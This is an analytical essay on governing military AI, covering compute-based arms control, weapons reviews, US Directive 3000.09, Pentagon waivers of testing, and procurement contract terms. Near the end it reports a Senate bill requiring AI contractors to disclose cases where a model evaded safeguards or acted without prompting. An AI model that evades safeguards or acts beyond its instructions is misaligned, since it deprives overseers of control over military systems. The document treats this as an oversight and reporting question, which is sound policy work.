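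The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons, but its members have never agreed on a verification regime. Fujimoto and Benz say this is because the field involves many governments and private companies, research skills have spread around the world, and most of the technology also has peaceful uses. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after it joined, and the convention had no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol on inspections, partly to protect defence and commercial secrets.

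Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify than biology, because software is intangible and changes quickly. That seems right for small models such as target detectors, which leave no stockpile to find and are hard to tell from civilian products. The nuclear comparison works better for the largest training clusters, because they are few, costly and visible. A treaty that covered only those clusters would be much more likely to be enforceable.

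### Could governments lose the chance?

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the paper is about catastrophically dangerous models, whoever builds them. Its plan relies on much the same verification steps. States would ban training above a compute threshold, gather chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that makes the threshold less effective.

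Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose this option and rates five as almost impossible to reverse. These include developing a dangerous model, because training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips but running it takes only a few. The leading open models occupy about a terabyte, and no state can prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy.

Better algorithms are also almost impossible to reverse. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose that training a certain model now takes 10,000 accelerators running for a year. After about two years of progress at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest, 1,000 accelerators could train it in the same time. The project would then fit in a building that satellites are likely to miss. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*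 (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts regularly revise the threshold, but each time they lower it, it covers smaller sites that are harder to find.

Chipmaking may also spread to more countries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the industry's current concentration will give governments enough leverage until some time between 2032 and 2036. Even if work began now, most chips in use would not have built-in metering before mid-2032, so the metering could easily arrive too late.

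Barnett is convincing about the direction of these changes but admits that nobody knows where the point of no return lies. Target detectors and open-weight language models have already passed it. But armies also care about their advantage over a rival, and a capability that has become easy to obtain is available to both sides. Limits on the largest clusters could therefore retain some military value in cyber operations, where the newest models matter most, even as older capabilities spread.

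Barnett recommends four fairly cheap steps: finding existing chips, keeping chipmaking equipment in few countries, developing monitoring technology, and exchanging information with China about large data centres. The first three would also strengthen export controls, so they are worth considering even if no treaty follows. Barnett acknowledges the risk that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. States might also refuse to let anyone track the chips in their military data centres, which are the chips a treaty on military AI would most need to track.

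### What governments have agreed so far

Governments have agreed on principles for military AI but not on limits to its computing power. In 2023 the United States launched a non-binding political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which dozens of states have endorsed. It covers matters such as legal reviews, testing and personnel training. A series of summits that began in The Hague the same year has produced similar texts. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but set up no way to check compliance.

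The UN-backed talks in Geneva in November 2026 came closer to binding rules. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, according to Løvold. Halfway through, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The conference still failed to open treaty negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to both American and Russian opposition. Experts will keep drafting a text until 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Under the consensus rule, Russia or the United States could block that too.

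The Geneva talks cover weapons that select and attack targets without a human operator, not the computers that train or run military AI. A binding protocol on autonomous weapons would still let a headquarters run a language model of any size. A cap on computing power would do little to limit autonomous weapons, because drones need so little of it.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, and point to confidence-building measures, in which states share information without accepting limits. The United States and China could start by telling each other where their largest AI data centres are. Each could check much of the other's list by satellite, without inspectors.

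## Which standards must a system meet before armed forces may use it?

A defence ministry can inspect its own weapons without satellites or a rival's consent. It can read the test reports, question the developers and keep a system out of service until it is satisfied. Deployment standards can also cover systems that chip controls miss, such as the target detector on a cheap drone. Their weakness is that the ministry applies them to itself. Even the EU's AI Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

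### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Government lawyers usually carry out this weapons review. They ask whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target, and whether a treaty bans it. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia, China, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The United States has not, but the Pentagon has required its own legal reviews since 1974.

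The protocol does not let states waive the review, but it sets no method for it and gives no outside body the right to see the result. A state that skips the review breaks international law, but other states would seldom find out because most governments keep their reviews secret.

Lawyers will find the review hardest for a weapon whose behaviour depends on its surroundings. The warship detector that Gupta and colleagues trained did well only on images like those it had learned from, so a lawyer who saw only its results on such images would badly misjudge it. The protocol also leaves open whether a retrained model counts as a new weapon. If it does, a unit that retrains its drones every few weeks would need a legal review each time.

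### British and NATO rules

The UK's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, came into force in November 2024 and covers all the defence ministry's AI, including headquarters software that a weapons review would not cover. Project teams must assess the ethical risks, test the system and keep monitoring it in service. Each major defence organisation appoints a senior officer responsible for its AI, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. But JSP 936 is internal policy, so the ministry can change it or make exceptions without asking Parliament, and a breach is mostly a matter for its own managers.

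NATO's six principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, are looser still. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability means that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Allies don't need NATO's approval or a waiver to use a weapon that falls short of these principles, and NATO has no penalty for ignoring them.

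### Directive 3000.09

American policy is more specific about weapons that choose their own targets. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires that such a weapon work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator.

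Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both steps. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve fielding. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are exempt, and so are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles.

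The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review. The directive itself sets no penalty for a breach. A programme that ignored it could lose its funding and an officer could face discipline, if their superiors chose to act.

The directive has never banned autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 revision grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart and a working group to guide officials but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, points out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in armed drone operations. The directive also excludes cyber operations and software that only recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing part of this gap by treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon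 system.

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026 in a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. He gave the department until 3 September and required a review every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued that officials should use the update to tighten the definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". A revised directive does not appear to be public yet, so the 2023 text remains the best guide.

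### One drone from design to fielding

Suppose the US Army wants a small drone that searches an area drawn on a map and attacks any tank it recognises, with no radio link to an operator. Most of the requirements it must meet depend on whether it is classified as autonomous. Human Rights Watch quotes the directive's test: whether the weapon can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The Army's drone can, so it needs senior review. A drone that loses its link after a pilot has picked out a tank, and then finishes the attack, is semi-autonomous and does not need that review, although it might carry the same chip and camera.

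| Step | What officials examine | Who can stop the drone | How it might go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Whether an operator selects each target | Officials who send it to senior review | The maker offers only a pilot-selected mode and adds the other later |
| Approval to develop | Design, test plans and a first legal review | Any of the three senior officials | The deputy secretary waives the senior review |
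| Developmental testing | Whether it recognises tanks and fails safely | The programme manager | The manager accepts the faults |
| Security authorisation | Whether an enemy could take it over or corrupt its software | The official who must accept the remaining risk | Officials waive department rules |
| Operational testing | Whether ordinary soldiers can use it under jamming | Army leaders, on the testers' evidence | The law requires this test only for major programmes |
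| Approval to field | Test results, training and the final legal review | Any of the three senior officials, or the lawyers | The deputy secretary waives everything except the legal review |
| Use and updates | Rules of engagement, and new tests after a significant change | The commander | Nobody reports the change |

The legal review is the only step here that no one in the department can waive, but it is also one of the narrowest. A lawyer can conclude that a drone would be lawful to use in an empty desert and leave it to commanders to keep it out of towns.

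Refusing a drone is easiest before development, when the Army has spent little and no unit is waiting for it. By the final approval, a factory may have built thousands. Small drones may also reach units by a shorter route since July 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth let colonels and officers of equivalent rank buy and test them, and reclassified them as consumables. Directive 3000.09 remained in force, but more of the work of spotting an autonomous mode fell to these officers, who mainly want drones that get through jamming.

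### Testing as a "blocker"

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy made this conflict of interest official policy. The memo from the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new name, calls for a "wartime approach" to removing obstacles. These "blockers" include security authorisations, testing and certification, and contracting, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.

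This power could be very broad, because Directive 3000.09 is department policy and not a statute. The directive has its own waiver procedure, which the board may have to respect. Under that procedure, the deputy secretary needs an urgent military need to grant a waiver, whereas the board can waive a requirement simply because it slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

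The board's place in the department makes the problem worse. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that the waiver team is in the office of the under secretary for research and engineering. The department had also put its chief AI office under that official in August 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. One under secretary therefore oversees the office that promotes AI, the office that checks whether it is responsible and the team that removes barriers to it. The same official also signs the first approval for an autonomous weapon.

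In *Governance as a “Blocker”*, Tillipman (2026) argues that the strategy wrongly assumes more oversight means less speed, and that it turns governance from a baseline into an exception officials can negotiate. The strategy also ties the term Responsible AI to models without suppliers' limits on lawful military use, whereas the department previously used it to mean assuring a system throughout its life.

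The department argues in the memo that moving too slowly is more dangerous than fielding AI that is imperfectly aligned with its users' intentions, and Hegseth has called testing and authorisation barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". This argument has some merit. If Russian jamming changes every few weeks, a drone that spends a year in testing may be useless when it arrives, and soldiers will die without it. Some authorisations also repeat another office's checks.

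But much of the delay may come from faults rather than the tests that find them. In a separate review of weapons testing, the GAO found that programmes attributed delays partly to problems found during testing. Without the tests, soldiers would discover the same problems in battle. The GAO also thinks that using better testing practices earlier in development could speed up delivery, which supports Tillipman's point that speed and oversight need not conflict.

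An army has good reason to test whether a drone hits tanks, because a drone that misses wastes money. It has less reason to test how often the drone mistakes a bus for a tank, because the passengers are usually citizens of another country. A waiver board that judges requirements by how much they slow deployment will probably weaken tests for such mistakes the most.

### Fewer people to do the checking

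The department has weakened its oversight staff as well as the rules they apply. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees major weapons tests and reports to Congress, to cut its staff by about half, to 46. The following year's budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

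The Responsible AI programme was short of staff too. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that it had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026. The department then had 378 reported uses of AI. Its working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the GAO report. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI.

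The GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that respondents for four projects said no requirement matched the department's Responsible AI principles, and respondents for three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. Ten projects cannot represent all 378, and a project can be well tested even if its requirements aren't written in the official vocabulary. Still, if the people in charge don't know whether anyone will monitor a system, they are unlikely to notice a breach.

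Other changes in 2026 had more mixed effects:

- In July Hegseth created a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, as Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reports. This makes it clearer who is responsible, but it also gives the drones a powerful advocate.
- In September new procedures for AI-assisted software development took effect, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. If AI lets developers update weapons more often, testers will have more versions to check.
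- In November Hegseth issued guidance to shorten the approvals for weapons that shoot down drones, which Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes as historically lengthy. Speed is easier to defend here, because these weapons mostly attack machines.

Some parts of NSPM-11, however, contain safeguards. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* notes that the memorandum requires tests of security and reliability, and the summary by Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that commanders at every level remain personally accountable for their obligations under it. Personal accountability is a weaker safeguard if commanders cannot tell what the testers left out.

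### Rules that a tester can apply

Testers cannot fail a drone for lacking "appropriate levels of human judgment" because nobody has defined how much is appropriate. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want regulation to start from how AI models behave. They define a category of weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions, which existing rules do not distinguish from older autonomous weapons. They single out these weapons because they could cause unexpected escalation, perform unreliably in unfamiliar surroundings and weaken human oversight. They also want AI researchers involved at every stage, from writing the rules to applying them.

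For the Army's drone, a rule in this spirit might name the terrain, weather and jamming in which the drone may operate, set a maximum rate of wrong attacks and list the changes that restart testing. The mathematics shows what that would cost. If the true chance of a wrong attack is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below a chosen limit, testers need enough clean trials to bring that figure down to 0.05 at the limit, which works out at roughly

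n ≈ 3 ÷ p

To show that fewer than one attack in 1,000 goes wrong, testers need about 3,000 trials without an error. If any trial fails, they need more. Flying 3,000 sorties after every update is impractical, so testers would have to rely mostly on recorded video and simulation, and fly a smaller number of real missions to check that the simulation is realistic.

The same arithmetic is much less of an obstacle for software on a server. Under the January strategy, suppliers' newest models should be in use within 30 days of public release. A computer can put 3,000 test questions to a language model in an afternoon. Writing 3,000 questions like those a real headquarters would face under pressure is harder, but testers can do that once and reuse many of them.

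Precise rules have drawbacks. Developers may tune a model to the test, the enemy will look for conditions that the test left out, and someone has to decide how many wrong attacks are acceptable, which is not a technical question. Outside researchers also cannot easily check results that the army classifies. These problems don't make the vague standard any better, but they are reasons to revise the tests often and keep some of them secret from the developers.

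The Senate Armed Services Committee moved partway towards specific rules in June 2026. The text that the Arms Control Association describes would write the existing review into law and require human supervision, a way to stop the weapon, fail-safes and records of how the weapon selected targets. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. The records would address one problem with the reported 2024 test near Chasiv Yar, where the drones may have left no logs. Read strictly, the supervision requirement would ban the Army's drone, which is designed to work without a radio link. But a lenient reading seems more likely, because the committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

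### Enforcement from outside the ministry

Congress has the most useful power, because the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a statute. If the Senate committee's text became law, the department could no longer choose whether to keep the review, though much would depend on any exceptions in the law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on 8 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on deputy directors for operational testing, regional test hubs and an alternative testing pathway for designated programmes. These could restore some testing capacity, but they do not replace a fixed requirement to test autonomous weapons.

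Congress also needs to know when the department makes an exception. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI legislation, records a provision that would require the defense secretary to tell the defense committees about any waiver of Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, including the reasons, the weapon and the expected duration. That is quick for oversight, but a drone could be used in combat for a month before anyone in Congress learned of the waiver. The provision might not cover waivers by the Barrier Removal Board unless they involved the directive.

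Auditors and inspectors general can see more than most legislators, but they cannot stop the armed forces from using a weapon. The department accepted the GAO's two recommendations on Responsible AI, which were to define the council's role and fix the staff shortage, but the GAO cannot make it carry them out. Inspectors general can investigate breaches from inside, but the president can dismiss them, as President Trump did with the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

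American courts offer little help to anyone who wants to block a weapon in advance. In 2010 a federal judge dismissed a suit by Anwar al-Awlaki's father, who wanted to stop the government from killing his son in Yemen. The judge held that the father had no standing and that much of the case was a political question. Someone who feared an autonomous drone would face the same obstacles and would probably not know that the drone existed. Courts martial can punish a soldier who misuses such a drone, but only after the harm has occurred.

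Allies can refuse to connect their networks to a system they do not trust, or ask for test evidence before they buy it. NATO's military command bought a version of Maven in 2025, so it could demand proof that the software meets NATO's principles. A British commander could insist on the evidence that JSP 936 calls for before using an American targeting tool. Neither could stop American forces from using the same software on their own, and most allies depend too heavily on American intelligence and equipment to refuse often.

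## What can a defence ministry enforce through what it buys?

By the time a weapon or piece of software reaches its final tests, its maker has already chosen the training data, what records the system keeps and how an operator can stop it. Changing any of these late is slow and expensive. A defence ministry can influence these choices earlier through procurement (how armed forces buy equipment, software and services), because it can refuse to pay the supplier.

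### Acting before the weapons review

In *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, argues that a weapons review determines whether armed forces may lawfully use a system, while procurement can influence how engineers design it. The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but it does not prescribe training images or a software architecture. Engineers choose these, so a government that wants to influence their choices should write its legal requirements into the tender, the document that invites companies to bid.

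Article 36 requires states to review a weapon during its study and development, so a state that followed it faithfully would begin its review before the design was final. But procurement requirements also cover headquarters software that lawyers would not call a weapon, and a company that ignores a mandatory one loses the sale.

The argument works best for systems that a ministry commissions. When a ministry buys a finished language model, the company has trained it before any tender and mainly for civilian customers, so the ministry can choose among models but has little influence on their design. Allenhöfer hopes that if several large buyers set similar requirements, companies will build them into all their products, much as many firms apply EU rules worldwide. That could happen with drone makers that sell mostly to armed forces, but it seems less likely with large AI companies, which earn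 most of their money elsewhere.

Allenhöfer would make compliance with the law of war a condition of bidding, broken down into criteria that officials can verify, and award extra points for qualities such as traceability and robustness. If a ministry needs a quality, it must make it mandatory, because bidders can make up for lost points elsewhere. Suppose good record-keeping earns up to 10 points out of 100, and price and performance earn the other 90. A company that keeps no records but scores 85 on price and performance beats a company with perfect records that scores 74 on them, by 85 points to 84.

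### What a ministry can demand at each phase

The SIPRI study *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) divides a typical purchase into six phases. The table applies these phases to a hypothetical purchase of software that scans drone footage and marks possible enemy tanks for a headquarters to examine.

| Phase | What the ministry can demand | What can go wrong |
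|---|---|---|
| Needs | A reason to use AI here instead of more analysts | A supplier with a product to sell defines the problem |
| Specification | Limits on missed tanks, false alarms and missing records | Officials write "reliable" and give no number |
| Solicitation | Test results, the origin of the model and its data, and a list of subcontractors | Bidders withhold details as trade secrets |
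| Selection | A trial on footage that no bidder has seen | The ministry has nobody who can run the trial |
| Contract management | Acceptance tests, notice of updates and the right to withhold payment | An update changes the software after it has passed |
| Review | Records of errors and near misses, before any renewal | The headquarters already depends on the software |

A ministry usually has the most leverage in the first four phases, while companies are still competing. Goussac and Boulanin emphasise specification, because requirements left out at that stage are hard to add later, and the contract, because it determines what the supplier must prove and who is responsible for a failure.

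With software, the phases often overlap because the supplier keeps updating the product. The contract therefore has to define which updates require a new acceptance test. Allenhöfer wants a similar term that would require the supplier to cooperate with repeated legal reviews and make any changes needed to pass them.

### Turning traceability into a contract term

Most official principles for military AI include traceability, which means roughly that people can reconstruct how a system produced an output and what someone did with it. That is as hard to test as "appropriate" human judgment, so for the tank-spotting software a ministry could write something like this instead:

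- **Log:** Each time the software marks a vehicle, it saves the image, the time, the version of the model, the model's confidence score and the officer's decision. Users cannot alter these records, and the ministry keeps them for five years.
- **Error rate:** Fewer than one in 1,000 marked vehicles may have a missing or incorrect record.
- **Acceptance test:** The ministry runs the software on new footage until it has marked 6,300 vehicles, then compares the log with an independent recording of the session. The software passes if no more than two records are missing or wrong.

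A shorter test of about 3,000 records with no faults would give 95% confidence, as in the drone trials, but it would often reject good software. If the true rate were one in 10,000, ten times better than the contract requires, the chance of at least one fault would still be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

If the ministry allows up to two faults in 6,300 records, it has the same 95% confidence but rejects that software less than 3% of the time. Running the extra trials on a server costs little.

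Testers could then pick 200 records at random, run each saved image through the saved version of the model and check that they get the same score. This would expose a log that looks complete but lists the wrong model version. The check works only if the supplier keeps every version it has used. A company that regularly replaces its hosted model may not keep them unless the contract requires it.

After a strike on a bus, a perfect log would let an investigator find out whether the software had marked the bus as a tank and what the officer decided. It would not explain why the model made a mistake or make the software accurate, so the ministry would still need a separate limit on wrong identifications. A log is also harder to keep on an attack drone, because the explosion destroys it and jamming may prevent the drone from sending a copy first.

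### What ministries do in practice

Goussac and Boulanin found that states are speeding up purchases of military AI by working more closely with suppliers, buying in smaller steps and trying new ways to check that systems are lawful and safe. They drew on public statements, policy documents, research literature, interviews with selected officials and other experts, and a closed workshop.

They also found that states' legal duties and public commitments imply practical tasks for procurement officials. Officials should ask whether the AI is needed at all, keep an independent ability to test suppliers' claims, and make clear who is responsible for each decision. Finally, they found that the current reforms give states an opportunity to build these tasks into procurement.

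Their three recommendations are for states to:

1. Adapt their procurement processes to carry out their commitments on military AI.
2. Publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing methods.
3. Discuss procurement in international talks on military AI.

The study is a better guide to what ministries could do than to what they actually do. Goussac and Boulanin acknowledge that it "remains difficult to establish" how states apply their commitments within faster procurement. They describe reforms in three countries, without presenting them as typical, and give no example of a contract term that demonstrably made a system safer.

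In Ukraine, military units can buy directly from an online market of more than 1,000 products run by Brave1, a state initiative. A unit at the front has little time to question a supplier about training data, so most of the checking has to happen before Brave1 lists a product. Sellers reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review, but few details are public.

In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. It maintained that its existing rules on autonomous weapons still applied, but Goussac and Boulanin could not determine how officials would follow them on such a short schedule.

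Britain's 2024 defence procurement model allows at most three years for digital programmes. It does not specify how the Ministry of Defence's commitments on responsible AI fit into that process, though JSP 936, the ministry's directive on dependable AI, applies to the same projects. In November 2025 the ministry began piloting the AI Model Arena, which tests models against the ministry's own benchmarks. This is the most promising of the examples, because the ministry can use it to check suppliers' claims instead of taking them on trust.

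### Why the buying route matters

How much a ministry can demand also depends on the legal route it uses to buy. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman explains the main American routes.

Audit rights let a buyer inspect the supplier's records, tests or systems. Data rights determine what the buyer may do with the software and documents it receives, and what the supplier may do with the buyer's information. The table shows what each route usually provides.

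| Route | Audit rights | Data rights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial purchase | Usually few | Those in the supplier's standard licence |
| Negotiated federal contract | As broad as the supplier will accept | Broadest where the government paid for development |
| Other Transaction agreement | Largely whatever the parties negotiate | Largely whatever the parties negotiate |
| Model inside a contractor's product | Mainly over the contractor | Limited by the contractor's deal with the developer |

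The government most often buys AI as an ordinary commercial product. It gets the same terms as other customers, including the supplier's usage policy, unless the supplier agrees to more. It has even less room to negotiate when it adds an AI feature to an existing office-software licence, because changing the feature's terms means renegotiating the whole licence. A government office can also order through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for use across the government, but it must then accept GSA's terms.

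A negotiated federal contract gives officials more freedom, but it takes longer, so they often avoid it for AI. American defence rules generally give the military broad rights in software whose development it paid for, and much narrower rights in software a company developed with its own money, which includes most of the leading language models. Even through negotiation, the Pentagon is therefore unlikely to get a model's weights or training data unless it pays a great deal for them.

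Other Transaction agreements are defence contracts outside the ordinary procurement rules. In 2025 the Pentagon used them for deals worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Officials could use this freedom to obtain full logs and access for testers, but they might get neither if they are unprepared or rushed.

The military is furthest from the developer when a model comes inside another company's product, as Claude did in Maven. The contractor can pass on only the rights it has obtained. According to Pentagon guidance described in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), buyers can generally learn more from sources closer to a model's developer.

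Tillipman argues that the government buys AI in ways that make it hard to secure audit rights, data protection and safeguards against dependence on one supplier. In this view, that failure is more serious than companies' restrictions on the government, which have received too much attention in public debate. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy is likely to make the problem worse, because the quickest purchasing routes often give officials the least time or power to ask for these protections.

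### Neutrality, data and the GSA clause

The Defense Department buys more technology than any other part of the federal government. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* describes how the department's contract requirements can become de facto rules for the industry. American procurement rules in 2026 had several aims, and some were not about safety.

On 20 October, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy issued guidance on two White House principles for buying large language models, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The first requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. The second bars it from favouring what President Trump's 2025 order called "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Harper reports that compliance is mandatory. The guidance gives officials a template for choosing what information to request, along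 with standard wording for solicitations and contracts.

An intelligence officer would benefit from a model whose answers indicate when the evidence is weak. Neutrality is harder to test, because people disagree about what counts as ideological. Still, a ministry could enforce traceability with the same tools, by requiring documents with the bid and a matching contract term. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI called for standard contract language on independent testing and performance monitoring.

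GSA's AI clause changed a great deal between its first draft and its final version. The original text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined "American AI Systems". According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), an early draft would also have let the government use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". GSA dropped that licence in June.

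The final clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause lets the government test a language model automatically for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend its use at any time. The contractor has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards or performance. It must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service.

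A defence office that orders through a GSA contract with this clause gets these rights without negotiating for them. The power to suspend a model is especially useful because it can stop harm before a contract dispute is settled. But an official could also use it for political reasons. The June draft allowed a suspension only until the supplier had fixed its performance problems, but the final version has no such limit.

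The clause no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments", but it requires contractors to make reasonable efforts to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers the final text much less open to political abuse than earlier drafts, but warns that an administration could still interpret this duty broadly (quoted in Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

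### Bans on Chinese models

Governments can also use procurement to keep a rival's technology out of their own systems. Some US departments have banned Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, but private companies can still use them, according to a July 2026 CNBC report reposted on Slashdot. Under GSA's clause, contractors need not pass the foreign-control requirements down to models whose weights, code and training data are all public. This exception does not cover models for which only the weights are public, as is generally the case with the leading Chinese ones.

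On 20 November two House committee chairmen called for wider bans on Chinese AI models. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) announces their report, which followed a seven-month investigation that included Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The report recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. It warns that removing them later could take years and cost taxpayers billions, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

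The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also explains why such a ban is hard to enforce. It compares Chinese models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress spent $5 billion to replace. An inspector can find a Huawei radio on a tower, but a model is harder to trace because a developer can download it, retrain it, rename it and put it inside another product. A defence contractor might buy a coding tool without knowing that it runs on a version of Qwen. To enforce a ban, the Pentagon will probably need to make every supplier in the chain disclose which model its product is based on, and test some of the answers.

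A ban could reduce the risk of hidden flaws or a sudden loss of access, but it could also raise costs. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models because they lower costs across industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### Reports from large AI contractors

The Pentagon knows little about what happens inside its suppliers, and a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand aims to change that. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to disclose who can access their model weights, how they protect those weights, and cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting.

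Contractors would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours, and material vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete.

The bill would make problems easier to see only if companies noticed and reported them. It could also matter whether the $100 million refers to a contract's ceiling or to what the Pentagon spends, because a deal worth "up to $200 million" may pay much less. The bill's title refers to insider threats, and much of its text concerns stolen or sabotaged technology. The Pentagon could learn under the bill that a model had behaved strangely, but nothing in the bill's reported terms would limit how often targeting software may mistake a bus for a tank.

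### How strong is the buyer's position?

A ministry has less power when few companies sell what it needs. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for AI on its classified networks, but several of them mainly supply chips or cloud services. Only a few companies can supply the Pentagon with one of the strongest language models, and it has had fewer to choose from since its dispute with Anthropic.

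Suppliers can also influence the rules before they take effect. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of GSA's revised draft. GSA then softened several terms, but this does not prove that the companies forced the changes, because civil liberties groups had objected to some of the same language.

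Dependence on a supplier grows after the purchase. A headquarters that has trained its staff on one system and connected its data to it will hesitate to suspend that system in a crisis, even if the contract allows it. Under GSA's clause, a contractor whose failure ends the contract pays at most 25% of the order's value towards removing its system, and the government pays any remaining cost. A ministry can limit this dependence by requiring data in formats that a competitor can use and by testing a replacement before it needs one.

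All of this takes skilled people. Goussac and Boulanin list a shortage of skilled workers among the obstacles to buying military AI, and the Pentagon's Responsible AI programme, for example, is understaffed. Outside evaluators could do some of the testing, but the ministry still needs someone who can tell a good test from a bad one. Otherwise, a detailed contract may produce hundreds of pages of supplier documents that nobody can assess.

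Secrecy makes it harder for anyone else to check. Companies protect trade secrets, armed forces classify test results, and the full terms of important AI agreements are often not public. If a ministry decides not to enforce a safety term, legislators may never find out. The civilians the term was meant to protect are not parties to the contract, so they could rarely enforce it.

Procurement also gives a ministry almost no control over another country's armed forces. An alliance can do a little more, since NATO members could agree on common requirements for the systems they buy, but those requirements would apply only to their suppliers, not to rival states.

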